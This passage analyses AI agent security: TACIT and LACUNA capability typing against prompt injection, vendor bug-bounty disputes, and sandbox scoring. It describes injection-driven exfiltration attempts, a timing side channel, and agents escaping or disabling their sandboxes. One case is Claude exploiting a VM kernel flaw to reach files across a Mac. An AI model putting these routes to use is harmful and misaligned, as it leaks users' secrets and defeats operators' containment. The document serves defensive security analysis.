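In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present TACIT, an MCP server that accepts Scala programs from an agent. They trust the compiler, the system that runs compiled programs, TACIT's own library and, optionally, a local language model that may read secrets. They don't trust the cloud-hosted model that powers the agent, the agent's own software, any program it submits or any outside content. They assume that the cloud model may be cooperating fully with an attacker.

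TACIT represents each resource, such as a folder or a set of web hosts, as a capability token, and a program can use the resource only through that token. Scala's compiler works out which tokens each piece of code could use before the program runs, whereas AgentCap checks its tokens when a call arrives.

It does this through types. A type describes what a value can be, such as text or a number, and Scala can add a capture set, which lists the tokens that the value might use. A function that turns text into text and uses a network token called net has the type `String ->{net} String`. A function with the type `String -> String` has an empty capture set and is called pure. It can't print, write to a file or send anything. If a program expects a value with capture set D, the compiler accepts one with capture set C only if

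C ⊆ D.

When an agent's program reads a protected file, TACIT returns the contents in a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can't open the wrapper. It can only pass a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result.

### A program that tries to send a secret

Suppose an injection persuades the agent to submit this program:

```
requestFileSystem(folder) {
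  requestNetwork(Set(host)) {
    val secret = readClassified(file)
    secret.map(text => httpPost(address, text))
  }
}
```

The compiler handles it as follows:

1. The first two lines request a token for the folder and a token for the host. Call the second one net.
2. The third line reads the protected file, so `secret` has the type `Classified[String]`.
3. The fourth line gives `map` a function that sends text to an address. Sending requires net, so the function's type is `String ->{net} String`.
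4. The `map` method requires an empty capture set. Since {net} is not a subset of ∅, the compiler rejects the program and reports that net can't flow into an empty set.

No line of the program runs, so TACIT never opens the file. The agent receives the error message and can try something else.

| Another attempt | Result | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Request network access inside the function | Rejected | The request itself needs a token, so the function isn't pure |
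| Keep the network token for use after its block ends | Rejected | The type of the block's result can't include the token |
| Use a type cast to hide the token from the compiler | Rejected | Safe mode, a restricted form of Scala, forbids unchecked casts |
| Convert the wrapper to text and send that | Runs, but sends only a placeholder | The library never includes the contents in the text |
| Put the secret in an error message | Runs, but the agent doesn't see the message | The library contains errors while the program runs |

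The last two depend on the library rather than the compiler. So do limits on particular values, because the library checks each file path and host name when the program runs.

The agent can still do useful work with a secret. For example, it can have the local model summarise a confidential contract, and the summary stays in a wrapper. When the program prints the summary, the user sees the text but the agent receives only asterisks. Odersky and colleagues consider this an advantage over CaMeL, whose labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text.

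### Security and task success in TACIT's tests

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 user tasks with each of 10 injections and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain the secrets, for 131 trials per model. They ran each trial twice, once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text.

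| Model | Leaks without → with the wrapper | User tasks completed without → with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 0 | 83.3% → 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 → 0 | 88.3% → 90.0% |

Sonnet resisted all 120 injection trials even without the wrapper, so those trials are little evidence of what the wrapper adds. Most of the leaks came when the user asked MiniMax for the secrets, which it revealed in 8 of 11 cases. The attacks were designed to persuade a model rather than to find a bug in the compiler, although some included ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets. The case for the wrapper therefore depends mainly on the type rules, and the trials serve as a check that the implementation follows them. Sonnet's higher completion rate with the wrapper may be an artifact of the tests, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user when it worked without the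 wrapper.

Agents completed about as many tasks when they had to write Scala. In simulated customer service, three models each had a completion rate 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 125 with TACIT and 130 without it. But the customer service tools returned ordinary data without a wrapper, so that test measured the effect of writing Scala, not of working with data the agent can't see.

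### LACUNA and gaps in a program

*LACUNA*, from an overlapping team at EPFL, uses the same features of Scala but lets the model write parts of the program that runs the agent. A developer writes an ordinary program and leaves gaps in it, each with a description of the task and the type of the result. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks that code as if the developer had written it, so the code can use only the variables, functions and tokens available at that point in the program. The code can contain further gaps, which the model fills in the same way.

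The basic guarantee covers mistakes by an uncompromised model. For example, a program holds a balance of 100 and requests code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as a number. The model writes code that subtracts 50 but returns a sentence. A system that checks types only while code runs could change the balance before it detects the error. With *LACUNA*, the compiler rejects the whole code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100.

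This guarantee offers little protection against a hostile model, because ordinary types describe what an action returns, not which files it may access. To protect against an attacker, the developer has to turn on safe mode and capture checking, Scala's system for tracking tokens.

| | An honest model's mistakes | A hostile or hijacked model |
|---|---|---|
| Required checks | Ordinary type checking | Type checking, capture checking and safe mode |
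| What the compiler enforces | The code uses names that exist and returns the right type; rejected code changes nothing | In addition, the code uses only the tokens available at the gap and can't keep them for later |
| What can still go wrong | Code with the right types does the wrong thing | Code misuses a token that the task requires |

Without safe mode, generated code needs no token to start another program or to use reflection, which means finding and calling parts of a program by name while it runs. *LACUNA* therefore advises developers to treat such code as ordinary untrusted code.

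The next table compares the designs on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks also used to test AgentCap. Each row covers about 950 trials with injections, and the figures for CaMeL come from its original evaluation.

| Model | Design | Banking tasks completed | Office | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
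| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *LACUNA* | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | *LACUNA* | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

All three designs stop nearly every attack. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task success as comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for Gemini, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT's success rate was 28.5 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on office tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks.

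It is also unclear how much the ban on side effects contributed to TACIT's result. According to TACIT's instructions to the model in these tests, any side effect inside `map` would run immediately, which suggests the tests allowed some side effects. The main protection may have been that hostile text stayed in a wrapper and never reached the agent's own prompt.

*LACUNA* reduced task completion more in a separate test on 392 customer service tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it completed 76.0% of them, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls, or about 55 fewer tasks. Its abstract describes this as "on par", but a business would notice the difference. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code the model wrote for retail tasks. A weaker model did badly with either method, and the compiler rejected 89% of its code on telephone support tasks. Rejected code can't do harm, but a model that writes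 poor Scala also can't complete its tasks.

### What each design excludes

| Design | Outside its guarantee |
|---|---|
| CaMeL and CaMeLoT | A hostile user; false output from tools that the policy trusts; for CaMeLoT's advance check, facts known only at run time |
| TACIT | Wrong answers; side channels such as timing; what outside programs do once the agent starts them |
| *LACUNA* | Code that is valid but wrong; misuse of resources that the developer supplied; endless loops and excessive cost |

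TACIT's threat model is broader than CaMeL's in one respect, since its wrapper is meant to keep secrets from the model even if the user asks for them.

### Errors in the compiler and the library

TACIT's reusable library is only about 1,000 lines long, but the trusted computing base also includes the Scala compiler and the system that runs its output, which are far larger. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the type system underlying capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no full argument that safe mode provides its claimed guarantees. Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable".

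Some trusted code has to break safe mode's rules to open files and network connections. Scala's *Safe Mode* explains that a programmer can mark such code as assumed safe, but is then responsible for verifying it. If someone marked a function this way and it secretly logged its input, the compiler would still let agents use it on protected data.

The released software has also differed from the design. According to lampepfl's *TACIT*, the README in the EPFL team's code repository, the software originally used a filter for forbidden code patterns in place of the compiler's safe mode. Such a filter has the same weakness as Antigravity's incomplete lists. Glama's *TACIT*, a later copy of the README in a software directory, describes safe mode as on by default in one passage and as an optional addition to the filter in another, so an operator should turn safe mode on explicitly.

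### Resources broader than the task needs

If the compiler and library work correctly, they limit the agent to the set of tokens its program can obtain, but a person has to choose that set, just as a person has to choose which calls a tool policy permits. *LACUNA* states that the protection is only as tight as the resources a developer supplies, and describes its successful injections as consistent with this limit.

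TACIT's network settings show how K can grow unnoticed. In the example program, the agent named the host it wanted to contact. An operator can set an outer list of permitted hosts, but without one, only the program's own list applies, according to Glama's copy of the README. The newer version also has functions that send a wrapped secret to a permitted host, so an agent can log in to a service without seeing the password. If the README is accurate, an operator who hasn't set the outer list lets the agent decide who receives the secret. The compiler would still reject the example program, but it would accept one that used these functions. The default for files is safer, because the agent can open only folders inside the one where the server started.

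The wrapper also protects only a file's secrecy. By default, the agent can overwrite protected files with its own content, including files that control who can log in to the computer. An operator can disable these writes, and should unless the task requires them.

### Information in permitted results

In TACIT's only failure on AgentDojo, a user asked the agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had added a recommendation for another hotel to the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the attacker's recommendation. The test counted this as a successful attack because the attacker's text appeared in the reply, although the data-flow policy allowed the agent to show reviews to the user.

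In a more harmful version, hidden instructions in a contract could lead the local model to write a false summary. Types would keep the summary in its wrapper so that it reaches only the user, but they can't ensure that it is true, and the user might sign the contract because of it.

A program's running time can also leak secrets. Odersky and colleagues note that an agent could make a pure function run longer when one bit of a secret is 1. An agent can submit many such programs, so an operator might limit how many can read the same secret. TACIT's optional time limit doesn't prevent this leak and, according to the README, isn't a sandbox boundary.

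### Tools that the compiler can't check

The compiler checks only the Scala code that the agent submits to TACIT. Most coding agents also have their own tools for running commands, editing files and fetching web pages, and lampepfl recommends switching those off. If an operator leaves the shell on, the agent can use it to run commands that the compiler doesn't check.

Agents also need programs that don't use capture checking, such as Git or a compiler for another language. TACIT can limit which of these a program starts but not what they do afterwards. Odersky and colleagues suggest allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, Scala's standard build tool, but neither is safe in every project. Codex trusted such Git commands until Fogel showed that they could change files, and `sbt` runs whatever code a project's build files contain. An agent that can edit those files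 and start `sbt` can therefore run code that safe mode hasn't checked, just as the agent on the example laptop could through the task runner.

An operator could deny the agent write access to the build files, but the project's tests are also code, and a coding agent usually has to write and run them. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical, and for a coding agent, that sandbox is the only limit on the code it writes and then tests.

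## Who relies on a published threat model

A developer who adds such a sandbox usually has to trust the vendor's account of what it stops. That account is a threat model, even if the vendor doesn't call it one, and people rely on it for different decisions. The vendor's staff decide whether a bug report deserves a payment, a fix or a public warning. Researchers decide what to test and when to publish. Buyers decide whether to approve the product, operators decide which files and accounts to connect to it, and evaluators decide which models they can safely test in it. Public bodies record flaws and rate their severity.

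In 2026 vendors and researchers repeatedly disagreed about whether a flaw crossed a boundary that the vendor had promised to enforce. The vendor was often deciding only whether a report qualified for its reward programme, but buyers and operators had little other information to judge whether they were safe.

### Three disputes over Cursor

Many vendors run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Cursor runs its programme through HackerOne, which receives and sorts the reports. A report that shows no security impact is labelled "Informative".

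One dispute concerned a feature of Cursor's command-line agent that gives the agent a fresh copy of a project to keep it away from the developer's own files. Manifold Security found that creating the copy ran a command from the project's settings before the developer had said whether they trusted the project. The command ran outside the sandbox, even when the sandbox was switched on. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Manifold reported this on 20 July 2026, and a new build on 23 July made the command wait until after the trust prompt. Cursor closed the report as informative on 29 July.

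Manifold says Cursor gave two reasons: the attack needs a user to clone or open a hostile repository, and the report didn't demonstrate a way past workspace trust. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the fix, which made the command wait for the trust prompt. The first would also have excluded a 2025 flaw that started the same way, but Cursor patched that flaw, which has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Cursor published no advisory, and its July changelog doesn't list the corrected build. Manifold adds that the sandbox problem remains, so a project's setup command still runs unconfined once a developer accepts the project.

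The AI security company Mindgard waited much longer for an answer. In December 2025 it found that Cursor on Windows could run a program from an opened project in place of the developer's copy of Git. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* records that the first reviewer closed the report as out of scope on 16 January 2026 and that HackerOne reopened it the same day after reproducing the flaw. Mindgard got no reply to its later requests for updates and published the details on 14 July.

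Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) defends the decision on scope but apologises for not telling Mindgard about it promptly. Cursor holds customers responsible for the repositories, prompts and MCP servers they bring in, and offers a setting called Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. This was a weak answer, because the October 2025 version of Cursor's *Agent Security* explains that the setting is off by default and that restricted mode breaks the AI features. It also calls a basic text editor a better choice for untrusted repositories, so a customer who followed that advice wouldn't use Cursor on them.

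The dispute directly affected at least one buyer, who wrote in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, on Cursor's forum, that their security team had paused the use of Cursor. Press reports quoted a spokesperson as saying that Cursor had addressed the flaw on 13 July, but the customer could find no advisory or version number to show the team. The customer's own test suggested that the planted program no longer ran, but Cursor had mentioned only Workspace Trust in its statement at the time. Cursor later confirmed in the same thread that it had changed how the editor finds Git, and accepted the criticism of its communication. In its August update, Cursor tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

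INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rated the flaw as high severity in its entry *CVE-2026-63093* (2026). That rating doesn't contradict Cursor's position on scope, because severity describes what an attacker gains from a flaw, not whether the vendor accepts responsibility for it. A buyer can't determine which version is safe from either the severity rating or the vendor's scope.

Cursor also reversed its decision on a third set of reports. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that let text from a web page or a connected service lead the agent to disable its own sandbox. In one, the sandbox took part of its boundary from a value that the model supplied. In the other, Cursor trusted a file's apparent location when it couldn't establish the real one. Ravia, of the network security company Cato Networks, reported both on 19 February 2026. Cursor rejected the reports four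 days later because its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers, even standard, harmless ones. Ravia appealed to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0 on 2 April, and each later received a severity score of 9.8.

The first decision excluded one route for hostile text, but the same text could also have come from a web search. The failure was in the sandbox, which is meant to hold even when the model has been misled. Excluding a route is reasonable only if no other route leads to the same failure. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026), the official record of the first flaw, appeared on 25 June, 12 weeks after the fix. An operator who updates only in response to such records would have kept the flawed version for those 12 weeks.

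### Google's and Anthropic's decisions

Google accepted Pillar's two Antigravity findings as valid but downgraded them as hard to exploit. In the replies that Cohen and colleagues quote, it said that exploiting one requires social engineering or a user who trusts a repository with hidden instructions. It also praised the reports' "exceptional quality".

CyberScoop describes another Pillar finding in Antigravity, which Pillar reported on 6 January. Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty. Like the task-settings attack that Google downgraded, this attack could start from hidden instructions in a file, and it defeated Antigravity's Secure Mode. Google's quoted replies don't explain why it treated the two findings differently, so an operator can't use those replies to predict which future findings Google will fix.

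Google has been more open about some other weaknesses. In November 2025, Willison noted that Google's page for bug hunters listed data theft and code execution through Antigravity's browser agent as known issues. Researchers couldn't earn a reward for reporting them, but operators could read about the danger and see that Google was working on it.

Anthropic received three reports about the virtual machine that Claude Cowork uses on a customer's computer. The security company Armadin took full control of the virtual machine on Windows and removed its network restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic replied four days later that the finding didn't qualify, because an attacker would already need to be running code on the computer.

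*CVE-2026-7574* (2026), from the security research group AHA!, describes a flaw in Cowork on Macs. Cowork checked the virtual machine's disk image when it downloaded the image, but not each time it started the virtual machine. A program already running under the user's account could therefore alter the image and keep a foothold inside. AHA! recorded no response from Anthropic in the seven weeks before it made the flaw public. AHA! issued the CVE identifier and estimated the severity at 8.7 itself, so neither is an independent judgment of whether Anthropic should have accepted the report.

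The third report, which the company Accomplish AI named SharedRoot, describes an escape from the virtual machine to the Mac. The researchers connected one folder and sent Claude a short message. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that Claude then read and wrote files all over the computer without a permission prompt. Claude had used a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to gain full control of the virtual machine. The researchers recommended sharing only the connected folders with the virtual machine instead of the whole disk. An operator who had read that Cowork exposes only connected folders would have been wrong about which files Claude could reach.

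Anthropic closed the SharedRoot report as informative and issued no direct fix. A later release of Cowork avoids the problem by running in the cloud by default, but TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* notes that people who still run it locally don't have this protection. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, reports that around 500,000 users were affected and that Anthropic addressed the issue. An AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view. A reader who saw only this entry could wrongly conclude that every local installation is now safe.

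### Whether the preconditions are fair

GitHub's *Raising the bar* makes the vendors' case about hostile repositories. GitHub hosts over 600 million repositories, can't vouch for all of them, and expects users to decide which to trust. In its view, cloning a repository is already a decision to trust the code, because Git hooks and build scripts run as a normal part of development. It says the same of asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted code. GitHub also reports that submissions demonstrating no real harm have risen sharply and that some bounty programmes have closed because of the volume. A clear list of exclusions lets its staff spend their time on reports that do demonstrate harm.

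Sorting reports quickly also produces mistakes. Tenable's *TRA-2026-27* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action that let settings in a stranger's pull request run commands with access to a workflow's secrets. A HackerOne bot dismissed the report within a day as a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and a later version fixed the flaw.

In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard accepts shared responsibility in principle but argues that users must be able to see the decision they are responsible for. Developers open unfamiliar repositories every day to review changes or investigate bugs, and they expect to read the files without running them. Mindgard adds that several Git tools had the same weakness as Cursor and that their makers treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it.

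Mindgard has the better argument about editors. GitHub stores a repository and the user chooses what to run, whereas Cursor ran the program without asking. A trust prompt would make the precondition fairer, but only if users understand what they are accepting. Accepting the prompt allows the early code execution that Datadog Security Labs found in Codex and Claude Code, and a user who thinks it only lets the agent read the files has not agreed to running code.

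The graph of reach helps to locate the disagreement. Let M be whatever the attacker controls at the start, R₀(M) its reach if the product works as described, and R₁(M) its reach with the flaw. The flaw then adds

R₁(M) \ R₀(M),

which is everything in R₁(M) that isn't already in R₀(M). In the Mindgard case, both sides agree that R₁(M) includes the developer's whole account. If opening a repository means trusting it, R₀(M) includes the account too, and the flaw adds nothing. If opening it only means reading it, the flaw adds the entire account.

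| Report | Where the attacker starts | Reach if the product works as described | What the flaw adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | A project the developer opens | Nothing before the trust prompt | The developer's account |
| Mindgard | A project the developer opens | Disputed | The developer's account, or nothing |
| DuneSlide | Text that the agent reads | Whatever the sandboxed agent can reach | The developer's account |
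| SharedRoot | Claude inside the virtual machine | Connected folders and approved destinations | Every file the Mac's user can reach |
| Armadin | A program already running on the PC | The files and network open to that program | Control of the virtual machine, without its network limits |
| AHA! | A program running under the Mac user's account | The user's account | A lasting foothold in the virtual machine, with possible access to approved sign-ins |

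Excluding attacks that require code already running on the user's machine is easier to defend. Such code can usually read the user's files and contact the internet, so controlling a virtual machine gives it little extra access. The exclusion is also common, and GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* applies it to all of the company's services. Anthropic's answer to Armadin was therefore reasonable as a decision about a bounty. However, the exclusion doesn't account for how long an attacker can stay or how easily defenders can find them. For example, a company's security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so an attacker can hide there even without gaining access to new files.

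This defence doesn't apply to SharedRoot, where the attack started inside the boundary that Cowork was supposed to enforce. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 does exclude widely publicised flaws until a patch has been available for 30 days. The patch for SharedRoot's kernel flaw came out in mid-June, so the rule would have excluded a report made in the following month. A vendor may reasonably refuse to pay for a flaw it was about to fix anyway. But customers are in more danger during those 30 days than before, because attackers can read about the flaw too.

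Anthropic and Cursor treat the same kind of failure differently. When Claude Code is set to accept edits automatically, it can change any file in the working folder, and other software may then run that file. Anthropic makes this the responsibility of the user who turns the mode on, while Cursor has issued fixes for several escapes of this kind. Cursor may therefore have more published vulnerabilities partly because it accepts more reports, and a buyer who compares products by their number of vulnerabilities could choose the one whose vendor takes responsibility for fewer kinds of failure.

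### NVIDIA's controls for operators

Operators must act before vendors and researchers agree, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* offers rules they can apply whichever side is right. The guidance, written by the company's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to test them, focuses mainly on prompt injection against coding agents. NVIDIA recommends that the operating system enforce the rules, rather than the harness.

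| Mandatory control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good destinations | Sending data to an attacker's server or giving the attacker remote control | Misuse of an approved destination, as with Cowork's file uploads |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Planting commands in files that the user's account runs automatically | Harmful files inside the project that other programs run |
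| Block writes to agent configuration, wherever it is | Planting hooks, skills or MCP settings | Files that other programs run but nobody regards as configuration |

Under the third control, NVIDIA would not let a user approve such a change through the editor, so the user would have to edit the file by hand. Cursor falls short of this standard because it protects its hook settings but lets its agent change the folders that hold rules and skills. Developers who like to have an agent write its own skills could not do so under this control.

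NVIDIA also recommends several controls without making them mandatory. The sandbox should prevent reads outside the project and have its own kernel, for example in a virtual machine. It should contain the whole editor, including hooks and the scripts that start MCP servers. Secrets should stay out of the agent's environment, with another component supplying them when needed. Operators should renew sandboxes so that code and credentials don't accumulate. If a user allows an exception, such as a network connection, the permission should apply only once.

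Confining the whole editor should arguably be mandatory too. The three mandatory controls would have let the agent write the Python program that Cursor's extension ran, because it was an ordinary file inside the project. Asking a person to approve every exception risks the loss of attention that Anthropic measured, so NVIDIA tries to keep the questions rare. Company-wide bans come first, and no user can override them. The agent can then read and write freely in the project, apart from configuration, and administrators can permit specific exceptions. Everything else requires a person's approval.

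The guidance excludes inaccurate or deliberately manipulated output, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility. If an injection leads an agent to write a subtle security flaw into the product it is building, the agent can do so while complying with every control on the list, and whoever reviews the code has to find the flaw.

### Scoring a sandbox

NVIDIA's list doesn't show a buyer which of two sandboxes is stronger. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review, tries to make such comparisons possible. The chief executive of Coder explains it in TechRadar. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and gives each a strength from 0 to 4:

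- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the limit works only if the confined program cooperates.
- 2: software outside the program's control enforces the limit, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nothing can undo it once it applies.
- 4: the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox at all.

A second scale, from 0 to 3, rates how finely an operator can adjust each layer. Suppose the coding agent on the example laptop runs in a kernel-enforced sandbox that allows access only to the project folder, its network traffic must pass through a proxy, and the harness keeps a log.

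| Layer | Arrangement in the example | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | The kernel confines the agent's processes | 3 |
| 2. Resource limits | None | 0 |
| 3. Files | The kernel allows only the project folder | 3 |
| 4. Network | A proxy that the agent can't bypass but an administrator can reconfigure | 2 |
| 5. Credentials | The kernel blocks the signing key, and the agent receives no passwords | 3 |
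| 6. Control of actions | A written instruction not to delete anything important | 1 |
| 7. Records | A log that the agent can't alter but an administrator can | 2 |

The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if layers 3, 4 and 5 each score at least 2. If sᵢ is the strength of layer i, the test is

min(s₃, s₄, s₅) ≥ 2.

The minimum of 3, 2 and 3 is 2, so the sandbox passes. Yet a task planted for the editor's task runner can read the signing key and send it anywhere without going through the proxy. The scores are correct for the agent's own processes but don't cover the task runner. The overall score would reflect the danger better if it covered every program that acts on the agent's files and used the result for the weakest one.

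The taxonomy also recommends stacking several products and taking the highest score at each layer, which works if they all confine the same processes. But if one product confines the agent's shell and another confines its MCP servers, the highest score overstates how well the less restricted of the two is confined. Adding a product also can never lower the score, even if it brings a new service that the agent can misuse.

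Coder's chief executive identifies two more gaps in the taxonomy. It doesn't rate what happens after containment fails, such as whether an operator can stop the agent and replace its credentials automatically. It also doesn't rate how soon a person learns about something unusual in a log, only whether the log exists. A strong log would not have shortened OpenAI's delay in stopping its agents after the alert on 19 July.

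The project has scored 26 products, nearly all from their documentation. SharedRoot is a reason to treat such scores with caution, because Cowork's documented boundary was narrower than the one the researchers found. The project also supplies a program that directly tests a sandbox's claimed protections, and a buyer should prefer those test results to the scores based on documentation.

Evaluators have the same difficulty with one another's environments. Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's environment from public disclosures, and estimated a 2 for the network layer and a 0 or 1 for credentials. The disclosures didn't cover file access or resource limits, and described compute isolation only as "highly isolated". With these scores, the environment would have failed the test for data theft because of its credentials, but its network layer would have met the threshold even though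 agents got through it.

### Advice, public records and binding rules

The best-known public documents on agent security are advice. OWASP, a security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks of agentic AI and a short guide to securing agents. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and covers how an organisation governs AI as a whole. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues attack techniques against AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, ranks how much an agent may do without a person on four levels, from "Intern" to "Principal". The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security against the theft of model weights from a laboratory, but these don't cover what an agent can reach.

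In his TechRadar article, Coder's chief executive finds that none of these documents scores an individual sandbox. An operator can still use OWASP's list to check whether a threat model has missed something, and a board can use NIST's framework to decide who answers for an agent's mistakes. But a vendor's claim that its product is aligned with these documents does not show that any particular boundary works.

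Public vulnerability records don't oblige anyone to act, although a company may require staff to install a fix within a set time after a vulnerability gets a high rating. That rule doesn't help if the vendor publishes nothing, as happened with Manifold's finding.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of software sold in the EU to report a flaw to the authorities when they learn that an attacker is actively exploiting it. This duty took effect in September 2026, and a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger it. As adopted, the Act will also require makers to publish information about the flaws they have fixed, starting in December 2027. If this requirement takes effect unchanged, vendors could no longer leave customers to learn about fixes from the press.

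Contracts can create duties sooner. For example, a buyer can make security advisories a condition of purchase or require a vendor to name the first safe version within a few days of a fix. Written terms often restrict researchers more than vendors. In its bounty policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until they receive written confirmation, and its promise not to take legal action applies only if they follow the policy. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for a fix.

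### Information that relying parties lack

| Relying party | Information that is often missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's reviewers | Which boundaries the product must enforce even after an injection succeeds | The vendor's own designers |
| Researchers | The reason for a rejection, and a date by which the vendor will decide | The vendor |
| Buyers | The first safe version, and which protections are off by default | The vendor |
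| Operators | Which programs on their machines run or obey files that the agent writes | The vendor for its own product, the operator for everything else |
| Evaluators | How each layer works, and what an agent could do by taking over a supporting service | Whoever runs the test environment |
| Public bodies | Whether a fix exists, and which installations it leaves unprotected | The vendor and the researcher |

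Cohen and colleagues suggest questions for buyers to ask vendors before signing. Some are about what the agent can reach, such as which local services it can contact and which commands run without approval. Others are about evidence, such as whether the product can distinguish the agent's files from the user's, and what it records when a trusted program runs something the agent wrote.

A vendor can't answer all of these questions for a particular laptop, because some answers depend on which extensions and background services the developer has installed. The operator has to list those programs and update the list whenever someone installs another.
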